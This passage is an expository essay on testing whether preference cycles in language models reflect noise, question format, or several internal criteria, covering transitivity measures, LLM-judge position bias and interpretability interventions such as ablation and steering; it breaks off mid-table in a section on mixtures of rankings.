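# Testing Whether a Model's Preference Cycles Come from Distinct Internal Criteria

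## What a preference cycle is and what an intervention can show

A preference cycle is a set of pairwise choices in which a chooser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time. Psychologists and economists have looked for such cycles in people since the 1950s. More recently, researchers have found them in language models, the AI systems that write text by predicting what comes next. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked GPT-OSS 20B which of two people a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

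No ranking can produce such a cycle. If a ranking puts the athlete above the executive and the executive above the old woman, it also puts the athlete above the old woman. So a chooser with a genuine cycle is doing something other than consulting one ranking. It may have several separate criteria, with different criteria deciding different comparisons. Other processes can produce exactly the same choices.

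### Three job candidates

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gave an example that needs only six numbers. Lightly adapted, it has an employer choosing between job candidates with these scores:

| Candidate | Ability | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

The employer compares two candidates at a time. If their ability scores differ by more than 1 point, the employer hires the one with the higher score. Otherwise, the employer hires the one with more experience.

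A and B differ by 1 point on ability, so experience decides, and A wins by 6 to 4. B and C also differ by 1 point on ability, so experience decides again, and B wins by 4 to 2. A and C differ by 2 points on ability, which is more than 1, so ability decides, and C wins by 4 to 2. The employer has picked A over B, B over C, and C over A.

The rule looks reasonable. Tversky's employer thinks ability matters far more than experience but knows that test scores are a little unreliable, and so ignores small gaps between them. But two gaps that the employer ignores separately add up to one too large to ignore. Tversky called the rule a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match. A semiorder is an ordering with a margin within which two items count as equal.

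The cycle is a practical problem because the order of the comparisons determines who gets the job. Suppose the employer compares two candidates and then compares the winner with the third. If the employer starts with A and B, C gets the job. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B.

### Choice probability and weak stochastic transitivity

Unlike this employer, real people sometimes answer differently when asked the same question twice, and so do language models. Tversky therefore defined preference in terms of choice probability. P(A over B) is the probability that the chooser takes A when the options are A and B, and the chooser prefers A to B if that probability is above one half.

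An experimenter can only estimate a person's choice probability, by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With a language model, the experimenter can read the probability directly. A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, labelled two options "1" and "2", told the model to answer with the number alone, and read off the probabilities of those two tokens. If "1" has probability 0.72 and "2" has 0.26, the choice probability for the first option is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.26), or about 0.73. The same prompt returns the same probabilities, so one reading is enough. However, the first token comes before any written reasoning, so this method measures the model's immediate answer, and a model that reasons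 before answering might choose differently.

Once choices have probabilities, the requirement that they fit a ranking needs restating. The usual version is weak stochastic transitivity: if A beats B more than half the time, and B beats C more than half the time, then A must beat C more than half the time. (Formal statements usually put "at least half" throughout, which matters only for exact ties.) In symbols,

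P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½ together require P(A over C) ≥ ½.

A chooser that picks A over B, B over C and A over C with probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.51 satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. Its choices vary on every pair, but the more frequent choices fit the ranking A, B, C. A chooser with probabilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.35 violates the condition because it picks C over A 65 per cent of the time, which completes a preference cycle. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) explains that the condition holds exactly when every option can be given a number such that the option with the higher number wins at least half the time. A cycle makes this impossible, since A's number would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's.

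How often language models make intransitive choices depends a good deal on the test. Song and colleagues gave ten versions of Meta's Llama models choices between simple gambles and found substantial evidence of intransitive choice in only 11 instances. Wasson and colleagues asked five newer models which of two moral violations was worse. Each set of questions covered seven moral principles, and 24 of the 60 sets fitted no single ranking. Part of the gap between these results comes from how the studies counted failures. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders in which a pair could appear and counted a failure only when the statistical evidence was substantial. Wasson and colleagues kept the orders separate, used the probabilities directly, and counted a set as a failure if even one of its 35 triples was intransitive, by however small a margin.

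### Attributes, criteria and evaluators

Ability and experience are attributes of the candidates, and an experimenter can change them by printing different numbers on the card. A criterion is an internal standard the chooser uses to rank options, and it may not match any attribute on the card. Tversky pointed out that one employer may see applicants in terms of intelligence and experience while another sees the same applicants in terms of competence and sociability. An employer who wants whoever will need the least training has one criterion that draws on both ability and experience. An employer who sees long experience as a sign of both good work and high salary demands has two criteria that depend on the same attribute, one favoring more experience and the other less.

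Walasek and Brown (2023) base a theory of choice on a similar notion. They propose that people can compare options only on particular "covering values", which may reflect their goals, motivations or current state, and that no universal scale underlies all of these values.

An evaluator is a part of the chooser that scores options and so influences the choice. It might apply a single criterion or blend many considerations into one score. An experimenter who varies two attributes and gets a cycle therefore has good reason to think that both attributes affect the choice, but this doesn't imply that the chooser has two separate internal criteria.

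### Four ways to get the same cycle

Suppose a record shows A over B, B over C and C over A. At least four explanations could account for it.

- The chooser has one ranking and applies it with random slips, and a limited number of trials happened to come out in a circle.
- The way of asking produced the cycle: a chooser that always takes the first name it hears will go round in a circle if the questions are "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?".
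- Several criteria inside the chooser each rank the candidates consistently, and different criteria prevail in different pairs.
- A single evaluator judges each candidate in the light of the rival beside it, so that A counts for more next to B than next to C.

We cannot tell from the record alone which of these explanations is right, and researchers who test for transitivity are mostly careful to say so. Song and colleagues say they are not trying to uncover a "cognitive process" behind the models' answers. Wasson and colleagues make no assumption about how the answers arise. Chawla and colleagues argue that a mixture of several orderings often predicts models' choices better than a single ordering does, but they claim only that the models behave as if such orderings existed.

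Running more trials helps rule out chance, since a cycle that arose by chance tends to disappear as trials accumulate. Swapping the order of the names exposes a chooser that always picks the first. The last two explanations are harder to separate. Suppose two machines both follow the employer's rule. One contains an ability evaluator, an experience evaluator, and a switch that lets the ability evaluator decide whenever the gap exceeds 1 point. The other contains a single evaluator that judges the pair as a whole, without ever ranking the candidates by ability or by experience. The two machines make the same choice for every pair of candidates, so no record of their choices, however long, can distinguish them.

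An intervention can tell the two machines apart. It changes one thing, holds the rest fixed, and shows which choices change. Only the two-part machine has a separate ability evaluator to disable. With that evaluator disabled, experience decides every pair, so A beats B, B beats C, and A now beats C as well. The cycle becomes a ranking because C's win over A depended entirely on the ability evaluator.

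What an intervention can show depends on what the experimenter removes. If the experimenter erases the ability scores themselves, both machines will rank by experience, since both need those scores to apply the rule. That result would show that the choice depends on information about ability, but not that a separate ability criterion exists.

An experimenter can intervene without altering the chooser, for instance by changing the options. With ability scores of 2, 2.4 and 2.8, no gap exceeds 1 point, and the employer's rule ranks the candidates A, B, C. With scores of 2, 4 and 6, every gap exceeds 1 point, and the ranking is C, B, A. A cycle that came from luck, or from a habit of choosing the first name, would not be expected to change with the scores in this way. The experimenter can also change the presentation, for instance by printing experience in larger type, to alter how much it counts.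 Tversky also intervened from outside, by designing options for which the threshold rule predicted a cycle before anyone had chosen. Such changes can reveal whether a cycle comes from luck or habit, but they can't distinguish the two machines, which would respond to new scores in the same way. Telling those apart requires examining their internal workings.

### Why the question arose for trained networks

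Researchers can examine the inside of a neural network, and shard theory gives a reason to look there for several influences on its decisions. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out the theory in *Shard Theory*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum whose central post is "The shard theory of human values" by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, describes the claim that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that are formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. LessWrong's *Shard theory* entry extends the account to artificial networks. When a computation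 inside a network leads to reward during reinforcement learning (training by reward), it becomes more likely to activate again for similar inputs. A network trained this way would end up with many such influences, each active only in some situations.

That claim is about how values form and does not by itself predict cycles. If ability and experience counted equally in every choice, A would total 8 points, B 7 and C 6, and the employer would rank them in that order despite using two criteria. A cycle requires the balance between influences to shift from pair to pair. Shard theory allows for such shifts because the influences depend on context, so a cycle is a natural place to look for shards. But an evaluator that judges each pair in context would also shift the balance between pairs.

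### Activations, directions, ablation and steering

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, which each layer transforms into new lists. The numbers it computes for a given input are its activations. They change with the input, whereas the network's weights are set during training and then stay fixed.

A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the entries in one of these lists, and it tracks some property. It is like a direction on a map, where "north-east" combines two coordinates and every town lies some distance along it. If a network has a direction for experience, a description of a veteran produces activations farther along it than a description of a novice does.

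Ablation removes only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction. After ablation, the later layers can no longer use that direction to distinguish the veteran from the novice. Steering adds or subtracts a set amount along the direction, so that the network processes the input as if it had more or less of the property. An experimenter who suspects a particular criterion can try to remove or strengthen it, then ask the network the same three questions again.

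Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried an intervention of this kind on a network trained to move through mazes that contain a piece of cheese. They found that the network pursued several goals, depending on the context, and that 11 channels (groups of activations) tracked the cheese's location. They steered which goal it pursued by changing a single activation or adding a simple vector to the activations. This is good evidence that a trained network can have more than one goal and that an experimenter can shift the balance between them. It is not direct evidence about preference cycles, because the experiment didn't offer the network options in pairs.

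The maze study also suggests that ablation can miss a criterion the model uses. Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as redundant and distributed, meaning that the network represents the same goal in several places. If a language model represents a criterion this way, an experimenter could ablate one copy, see the cycle continue, and wrongly conclude that the criterion played no part in it. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a direction may track experience accurately without affecting the choice. Only a change in the choices after ablation or steering would show that the model uses the direction.

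## The view that cycles are noise around a single ranking

The simplest of the four explanations is that the chooser has one ranking and sometimes makes mistakes in applying it. The usual version assigns each option a single hidden score and adds random noise to each comparison.

The noise view explains why people contradict themselves when they answer the same question twice, which a ranking alone can't do. It is also simple, since it tries to predict the choice in each of the 124,750 pairs among 500 options from little more than 500 scores.

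### Two models of a noisy ranking

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a precise version in 1927. Each time two options come up, the chooser draws a fresh score for each from a bell curve and takes the option with the higher draw. If option A's curve has average μ_A and spread σ_A, and B's has μ_B and σ_B, then

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. Equal averages give Φ(0), which is one half. If both spreads are 1 and A's average is one unit higher, A wins 76 per cent of the time. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which fits the model to language models' choices, sets every spread to 1, so that only the averages matter.

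The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, replaces the bell curves with a simpler formula. Each option has one score s, and

P(A over B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)).

The odds of A beating B are then exp(s_A − s_B), so a lead of one unit gives A a 73 per cent chance.

In both models, the option with the higher average or score wins more than half the time, so the choice probabilities always satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. A cycle can appear only by chance, in a finite sample of answers.

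### How easily noise makes a cycle

Suppose a chooser has no preference among three options, so every answer is a coin flip. An experimenter asks about each pair an odd number of times and records the majority. The three majorities can fall in eight equally likely patterns. Six match the six possible rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. The experimenter will therefore see a cycle 25 per cent of the time. Extra trials don't lower this rate, because the majority of even 1,001 coin flips is equally likely to go either way.

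Extra trials do make cycles rarer when the options really differ. If a Bradley–Terry chooser picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent of the time, it picks A over C 69 per cent of the time. With one answer per pair, a cycle appears in 22 per cent of experiments. With 11 answers per pair, the figure is about 10 per cent, and with 101 it is below 0.1 per cent.

With one answer per pair, the two directions of a cycle are also equally likely. The cycle A over B, B over C, C over A has probability 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.31, or 0.11. The reverse cycle has probability 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.69, also 0.11. This holds for any Bradley–Terry scores, because the odds around the loop always multiply to 1.

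### One score per option in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. They sampled 20 answers per pair, ten in each order, and tested the fitted scores on pairs left out of the fitting.

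The scores predicted the more frequent choice of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 92.0 per cent of those pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated chooser that answered at random. Cycles were also rarer in more capable models. The logarithm of the cycle rate had a correlation of −0.79 with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Mazeika and colleagues put the rate below 1 per cent for the largest models, although the value they give for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5 per cent. Their random chooser produced cycles about 33 per cent of the time, above the 25 per cent baseline, perhaps because 20 answers can split ten to ten, so the rate depends on how one scores a tie.

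Better models would show this pattern if they had the same kind of ranking with less noise, but the evidence for that is weaker than the 92 per cent figure makes it look. Most triples drawn at random from such a list include options far apart in the ranking (the 500 outcomes include both a kayak and a devastating asteroid impact), and almost any chooser would rank those consistently. The list contains about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 2.5 per cent implies roughly half a million cycles. These could all be near-ties, or some could be stable cycles among options that the model finds hard to compare. A cycle rate over random triples, which *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) also uses, cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

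### Estimating the error rate from reversals

To separate them, an experimenter needs an estimate of the noise that doesn't assume a ranking. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, obtained one by asking every question twice. In their "true and error" model, each person truly prefers one option in each pair but reports the other by mistake with probability e, which is below one half.

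A person reverses by answering correctly and then wrongly, or wrongly and then correctly. Each of these has probability e(1 − e), so

reversal rate = 2e(1 − e).

If 32 per cent of people reverse their answer on a pair, the error rate for that pair is 0.2, because 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The next step is to find the share of people, p, who truly prefer A. Some of those who choose A twice really prefer it, and the rest made two mistakes:

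P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e².

Suppose e, the chance of error on each choice, is 0.2. If 34 per cent of people choose A both times, half of all the people asked truly prefer A. If only 4 per cent choose A both times, errors account for all of those choices and nobody truly prefers it.

The same reasoning extends to three pairs. Suppose e is 0.2 on every pair and a person's true ranking is A, B, C. A single mistake, on A against C, produces a cycle with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8 per cent. The chance of producing that cycle in both of two rounds is 1.6 per cent. A person whose true preferences form that cycle would show it 51 per cent of the time in one round and 26 per cent of the time in both. Seeing the cycle once favors a real cycle by 4 to 1, and seeing it twice by 16 to 1.

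The full model allows any of the eight patterns to be a true pattern and estimates how common each must be to account for the answers in both rounds. A cycle counts as real if people repeat it more often than the estimated errors can explain.

These numbers also show why the direction of cycles can mislead. If the true ranking is A, B, C, the reverse cycle needs two mistakes and has a probability of only 3.2 per cent, so error alone would make one direction four times as common as the other. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this imbalance by making mistakes rarer on the widest gap, A against C. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, warns that neither an unequal count nor an equal one is a sound test of transitivity.

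### Retesting Tversky's gambles

Birnbaum and Gutierrez applied the model to gambles that Tversky had designed to produce cycles. The five gambles run from a 29 per cent chance of $5.00 to a 46 per cent chance of $4.00, and each step lowers the prize by 25 cents and slightly improves the odds. Someone who applies the employer's threshold rule, with the odds in place of ability and the prize in place of experience, can make cyclic choices.

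Very few people consistently chose in cycles. Of 417 students, five repeated the predicted cycle on the main triple and five repeated the opposite one, while 220 repeated the ranking that puts the best odds first. Among 327 others, who saw prizes 100 times as large, one person repeated the predicted cycle and one repeated the opposite. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 5 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second had truly cyclic preferences on that triple.

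Birnbaum and Gutierrez then tried to bring the cycles back by showing the odds as pie charts, as Tversky had done. When the charts carried printed percentages, the estimate stayed between 1 and 2 per cent. Without the percentages, it rose to 5.8 per cent, and a model with no true cycles fitted the answers far worse. They suggest that some people saw two similar slices as equal and so compared only the prizes. For these gambles, the noise view holds for the great majority of people but not for everyone.

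Results with other gambles are harder to explain as noise. Birnbaum asked 22 people to make each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. The gambles were designed so that picking whichever was more likely to pay more would produce a cycle. Seven of the 22 showed real cycles at least part of the time.

Language models need a different kind of repetition. If an experimenter samples one fixed prompt many times and the model picks A in 80 per cent of the samples, the reversal rate is 32 per cent and e is 0.2. But this only relabels the less frequent answer as error, and any cycle in the model's choice probabilities will then count as real. When the experimenter reads those probabilities directly, as Wasson and colleagues did, sampling error cannot explain a cycle. A defender of the noise view must instead claim that each wording of the question shifts the scores at random. To test that claim, the experimenter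 must repeat the choice in many wordings and treat reversals between wordings as the errors.

### Evidence from response times

The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models both assume symmetric noise, which pushes a comparison equally often in each direction. A looser version of the noise view requires only that the noise average out to zero. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) gives an example showing that such noise can produce a cycle in the choice probabilities themselves.

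Suppose A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 1, so A's true lead over C is 2 points. Suppose also that the noise on this comparison subtracts 3 points two-thirds of the time and adds 6 points one-third of the time, for an average of zero. Two-thirds of the time, the chooser then perceives C as 1 point ahead of A and picks C. Suitable noise on the other two pairs makes A beat B and B beat C, also two-thirds of the time. The chooser's majority choices then form a cycle even though the chooser has a single ranking, and running more trials will not remove it.

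Choice frequencies can't reveal such a case, but response times might. People generally decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. In the example, A's rare wins over C come from a perceived lead of 8 points, so they should be faster than C's frequent wins, which come from a perceived lead of 1 point.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a test. They conclude that a person prefers C to A only if, for every time limit, the person chose C within the limit at least as often as A. Suppose fast choices reflect large perceived leads. If C passes the test, then for any given size, leads at least that large favor C at least as often as A. The average lead therefore favors C, and because the noise averages to zero, the true preference does too. In the example, C fails because the fastest choices all go to A, so the test is inconclusive.

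They applied the test to two existing sets of choices between gambles, one from 60 people and one from 30. They examined every closed loop of options, such as A, B, C and back to A, and kept the loops in which the test settled every preference. On average, 19 per cent of a person's settled loops in one dataset and 14 per cent in the other were genuine cycles. The test also confirmed as genuine 19 per cent and 40 per cent, respectively, of the cycles in people's majority choices. The remaining cycles could be genuine or noise.

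The result seriously challenges the claim that all human cycles are noise, but it doesn't settle the matter. The proof concerns exact choice frequencies and response-time distributions, whereas people in these datasets made each choice only 12 times per condition or 20 times in all, so sampling error can still reverse the apparent preference between two closely valued options. The method has some independent support, because Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani found that it predicted people's new choices between gambles better than standard ways of estimating utility.

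The method doesn't apply directly to language models. A standard model does the same amount of computation for each token, so the time it takes to produce "1" or "2" doesn't indicate how close the options were. The probabilities of the two tokens can't replace response time, because they are the choice frequencies and the test needs a second measurement. The best candidate is the length of the reasoning that some models write before answering, which varies from one run to the next. An experimenter would first have to show, on questions where the size of the gap between the options is known, that this reasoning gets longer as the gap shrinks.

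### What the noise view predicts under intervention

If cycles are noise, they should concentrate among options with nearly equal scores. Widening the gaps should remove a cycle, whichever attribute the experimenter changes. For example, improving one job candidate's ability should work as well as improving their experience if it raises the total score by the same amount. Narrowing the gaps should produce cycles in triples that had none.

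Cycles should also run about equally often in both directions, once the experimenter accounts for differences in error rates between pairs. And they should not replicate. Three exactly tied options that produced a cycle have only a 12.5 per cent chance of producing the same cycle in a fresh set of trials.

On the noise view, no criterion inside the network is responsible for a particular cycle. Ablating a direction may change the scores, and so which options are nearly tied, but new cycles should roughly replace those that disappear unless the gaps between scores have grown overall. An ablation that destroyed the model's preferences altogether would push the rate of observed cycles up towards 25 per cent. An experimenter who counted only majorities could mistake that rise for a newly exposed conflict between criteria, but the choice probabilities would show that every pair had moved to 50:50.

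## The view that cycles come from how the question is asked

A cycle that returns every time an experimenter repeats the questions is unlikely to be noise, but it may still come entirely from how the questions are asked. Every prompt puts one option first, labels each option, and words the question in a particular way. Most prompts also require a choice, even when the model favors neither option. Each of these features can bias the answer the same way every time, producing a stable cycle that doesn't reflect any preference between the options.

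### A model that always picks the first option

Suppose a model has no preference among A, B and C and always picks whichever comes first. It picks A when asked "A or B?", B when asked "B or C?" and C when asked "C or A?". This is a perfect cycle, with every choice probability at 100 per cent. If the experimenter also asks "B or A?", "C or B?" and "A or C?", the model picks B, C and A. Averaged over the two orders, every pair is split 50:50.

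The same habit can produce a ranking. If the third question had been "A or C?", the model would have picked A, B and A, which fits the ranking A, B, C. Of the eight ways to order the options within the three pairs, two give a cycle and six give a ranking. An experimenter who sets the orders at random and then keeps them fixed will therefore find cycles as often as if the model chose by coin flip, but the same cycles will appear every time the questions are repeated.

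Repeating a prompt can't expose cycles that come from how the question is asked, because each repeat contains the same bias. The true and error model would count these cycles as real, since the answers to a fixed prompt never reverse. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study of 15 language models with more than 150,000 evaluations, scores "repetition stability" separately from "position consistency".

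A real model is more likely to have both a preference and a bias. Suppose a model follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the ranking A, B, C, and its log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.8 for A over C. Suppose also that being listed first adds 1 to an option's log-odds.

| Choice | First-named option comes first | First-named option comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 35% | 58% |
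| B over C | 80% | 35% | 58% |
| C over A | 55% | 14% | 35% |

The first column of percentages forms a cycle, and the second forms a cycle in the opposite direction. The averages recover the ranking A, B, C.

Averaging over the two orders gives the right winner whenever being listed first helps both options in a pair equally, even if it helps more in some pairs than in others. A cycle that remains after averaging must have another source. One possibility is a more complicated position bias, such as one that helps long answers more than short ones.

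### Evidence from models used as judges

Much of the evidence comes from language models that developers use to judge which of two answers is better. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, judge answers to 805 instructions. For each instruction, each judge compared answers from three models, two at a time. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

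GPT-3.5-Turbo behaved much like the model that always picks the first option. On more than 96 per cent of instructions, swapping the order reversed at least one of its three choices, and after averaging across the two orders, its preferences were close to 50 per cent. When Xu and colleagues counted preferences from 47.5 to 52.5 per cent as ties, 21 to 23 per cent of instructions violated transitivity. Without that band, at most 2 per cent did. They suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided the near-ties. A judge that always prefers the longer answer ranks answers consistently by length, which would explain the low figure.

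GPT-4-Turbo was less sensitive to order. It produced cycles on 0.25 per cent of instructions when the gaps between the three competing models were large, and on 2.9 per cent when all three were closely matched. In the closely matched set, swapping the order reversed at least one choice on 588 of the 805 instructions, and those 588 included 22 of the 23 cycles.

This supports the view that order causes cycles, but less strongly than it seems to. Xu and colleagues looked for cycles in the averages, so a simple push towards the first answer can't have produced these 22. Order also reverses a choice most easily when two answers are nearly equal, which is when noise produces cycles too. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's own comparison criteria contribute alongside position bias, because some cycles occur where order makes no difference. But in the closely matched set, that evidence is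 one instruction out of 217.

Their experiment with written reasoning is harder to explain by position alone. When GPT-4-Turbo explained itself before choosing, the number of closely matched instructions for which presentation order changed none of its choices rose from 217 to 301, but the number of cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, also found that written reasoning usually made judgments less transitive. They suggest that a model may apply different standards to different comparisons when it reasons in writing.

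Newer judges differ widely in how often they produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) asked three models to compare long answers to questions from sources such as Reddit and Stack Exchange. The cycle rate was 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5-flash. Swapping the order of the answers lowered agreement with human preferences by 1.7 percentage points for Llama and 2.0 for Gemini, but raised it by 0.5 for GPT-4o. Agreement therefore fell only for the two judges with more cycles, though three judges are too few to establish a link. The change in agreement also understates the effect of order, because some reversals raise agreement and offset others that lower it.

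Liu and colleagues found that a model's choices can depend on the order of the options and still form few cycles. When Mistral-7B compared summaries, it kept the same choice after a swap in only 60 per cent of pairs. Yet 95 per cent of the five-summary sets they checked contained no cycle, compared with the 12 per cent expected from coin flips. A model with a strong position bias can achieve this if the earlier item on a list always appears first in the prompt, so a low cycle rate does not prove that a model ignores order.

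### Evidence from choices between investments

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between portfolios described only by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. Using just two attributes makes it easier to see when a portfolio's position in the pair affects the choice. They presented each pair in both orders and corrected for position before testing transitivity.

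When a model's first two choices in a triple imply an answer to the third, their transitivity score measures how often the model chose that answer. A model choosing at random would score 0.5. Eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1.000, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

Several of the high scorers had an extreme position bias. When offered two identical portfolios, Gemma 4 (31B) and Claude 4.6 Sonnet put nearly all their probability on one label. After correction for position, they still scored 0.968 and 1.000 for transitivity. Buchanan and Foster link strong position bias to a different failure, in which adding a clearly worse third portfolio changes the odds between the original two.

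Position mattered most when the portfolios were close in value. Across the seven models whose internal scores Buchanan and Foster could read, position determined none of the choices in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It determined 14 per cent of the choices between a higher return and a lower risk, and 42 per cent of the choices between portfolios designed to be equally attractive.

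Wording affected transitivity even after the correction for order. Ministral 3 (8B) violated transitivity in 0.6 per cent of the scored triples with the standard prompt and in 10.7 per cent with a compact list of the same figures. For Gemma 2 (9B), a reworded instruction raised the rate from 1.4 to 11.0 per cent. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because Buchanan and Foster read the probabilities directly.

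The extra cycles may still reflect preferences. The compact list also cut Ministral's estimated aversion to risk by more than half, so the new format may have changed how much weight Ministral gave to risk, and therefore which portfolios were nearly tied. Experimenters can change the format deliberately to shift an attribute's weight, but here the change makes it difficult to separate an effect of format from a change in preference.

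### Controls for the prompt

The first control is to ask about every pair in both orders, which cancels any bias towards first or second place that is equally strong in both. Choosing one order at random for each pair is weaker, because the bias stays in each answer and cancels only across many pairs. When Xu and colleagues balanced the orders, GPT-4-Turbo's transitivity violations, including those involving ties, fell by 17 to 44 per cent compared with random assignment. When they compared overall win rates for 20 models, they found no cycles with balanced orders, but with one randomly ordered judgment per comparison, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

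Labels need a separate control from position, because if the first option is always "A", swapping the options changes both. Averaging over both orders then removes both biases but doesn't show which one affected the answers. Assigning labels at random, independently of position, separates the two. Buchanan and Foster tried randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, so in their task position probably mattered more than the letters.

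Paraphrases remove effects specific to one wording. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write ten versions of each comparison prompt, and judges performed differently on them although the meaning was the same. Paraphrases can't remove a bias that all the versions share, such as one caused by calling one option "the alternative".

Without a "no preference" option, a model that is indifferent on all three pairs must still pick a winner in each, and a consistent way of breaking ties can create a cycle. Adding the option addresses this but also changes what counts as a violation. With written reasoning, allowing ties raised GPT-4-Turbo's count of violations from 47 to 92, but Xu and colleagues' definition includes cases in which A beats B and both tie with C. A single ranking can produce that pattern. If A, C and B have scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the judge calls any gap below 1.5 a tie, A beats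 B and the other two pairs are ties. Only three wins in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, should count as a preference cycle.

One triple requires 120 prompts if each pair is tested in two orders, with two ways of assigning the labels and ten wordings. Testing a "no preference" option would require more.

### Separate conditions and repeated trials

The experimenter should look for cycles within each fixed combination of order, labels and wording, and again after pooling the answers. Pooling can hide cycles. For example, a model that always picks the first option can produce opposite cycles that average to 50:50. Averaging over different inputs can also hide them. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found average violation rates of only 0.8 to 4.1 per cent among judges of summaries, yet 33 to 67 per cent of documents had at least one cycle.

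Pooling answers across wordings can also create a cycle. Suppose the model ranks the options A, B, C under one wording, B, C, A under another, and C, A, B under a third. No single wording produces a cycle, but in the pooled answers A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

Asking about each pair in both orders helps show whether a cycle comes from the options or from their positions. A triple has three pairs and therefore six prompts, and choosing one order for each pair gives eight combinations of answers. If the options themselves produce a cycle strong enough to outweigh any position bias, all eight combinations show a cycle in the same direction. If the model simply picks the first option, two combinations give opposite cycles and six give rankings.

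How much repeated trials reveal depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so if A has a probability of 51 per cent, 20 trials will normally produce 20 choices of A. If we treated those trials as independent, we would calculate that a fair coin has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of giving such a lopsided result. But the 20 trials contain little more information than one trial, which shows only that A is more probable.

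Temperature 0 doesn't always give identical output, so Jahan and colleagues called each judge three times and took the majority answer. The majority vote guards against occasional glitches, but the three calls still aren't independent samples of a preference. Sampling at a higher temperature gives independent draws, but only for that one prompt, so the experimenter still needs to vary the wording.

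### What this view predicts under intervention

If the format causes a cycle, the cycle should depend on the format and not on the content of the options. Reversing the order of every pair should reverse a cycle that comes from position bias. Replacing the three job candidates with three holiday destinations that are just as closely matched, in the same arrangement, should leave the cycle in place. Raising one candidate's ability should change the model's choices only when the gap becomes large enough to outweigh the bias.

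Under the format view, unlike the noise view, the same cycle should return whenever the experimenter repeats the same prompts, and should disappear or reverse when the prompts change.

If a cycle comes from the question's format, ablating a direction that the model uses to favor whichever option came first should remove it, while ablating a direction that tracks experience should leave it intact as long as the options stay close. A cycle that runs the same way under every order, labelling and neutral paraphrase would be strong evidence against this view.

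## The view that cycles come from several criteria

If a cycle keeps its direction under every order, labelling and wording, it may come from criteria that disagree. Such criteria could produce a cycle in two ways. In a mixture of rankings, each answer follows one consistent ranking, but the ranking changes from one answer to the next. In attribute-wise comparison, the chooser uses every criterion in every answer, comparing the options on one attribute at a time and then combining the results.

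### Three rankings that average to a cycle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate a mixture with a student who lets his adviser choose where they meet. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. This happens because she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place.

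| Day | Ranking by distance | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |

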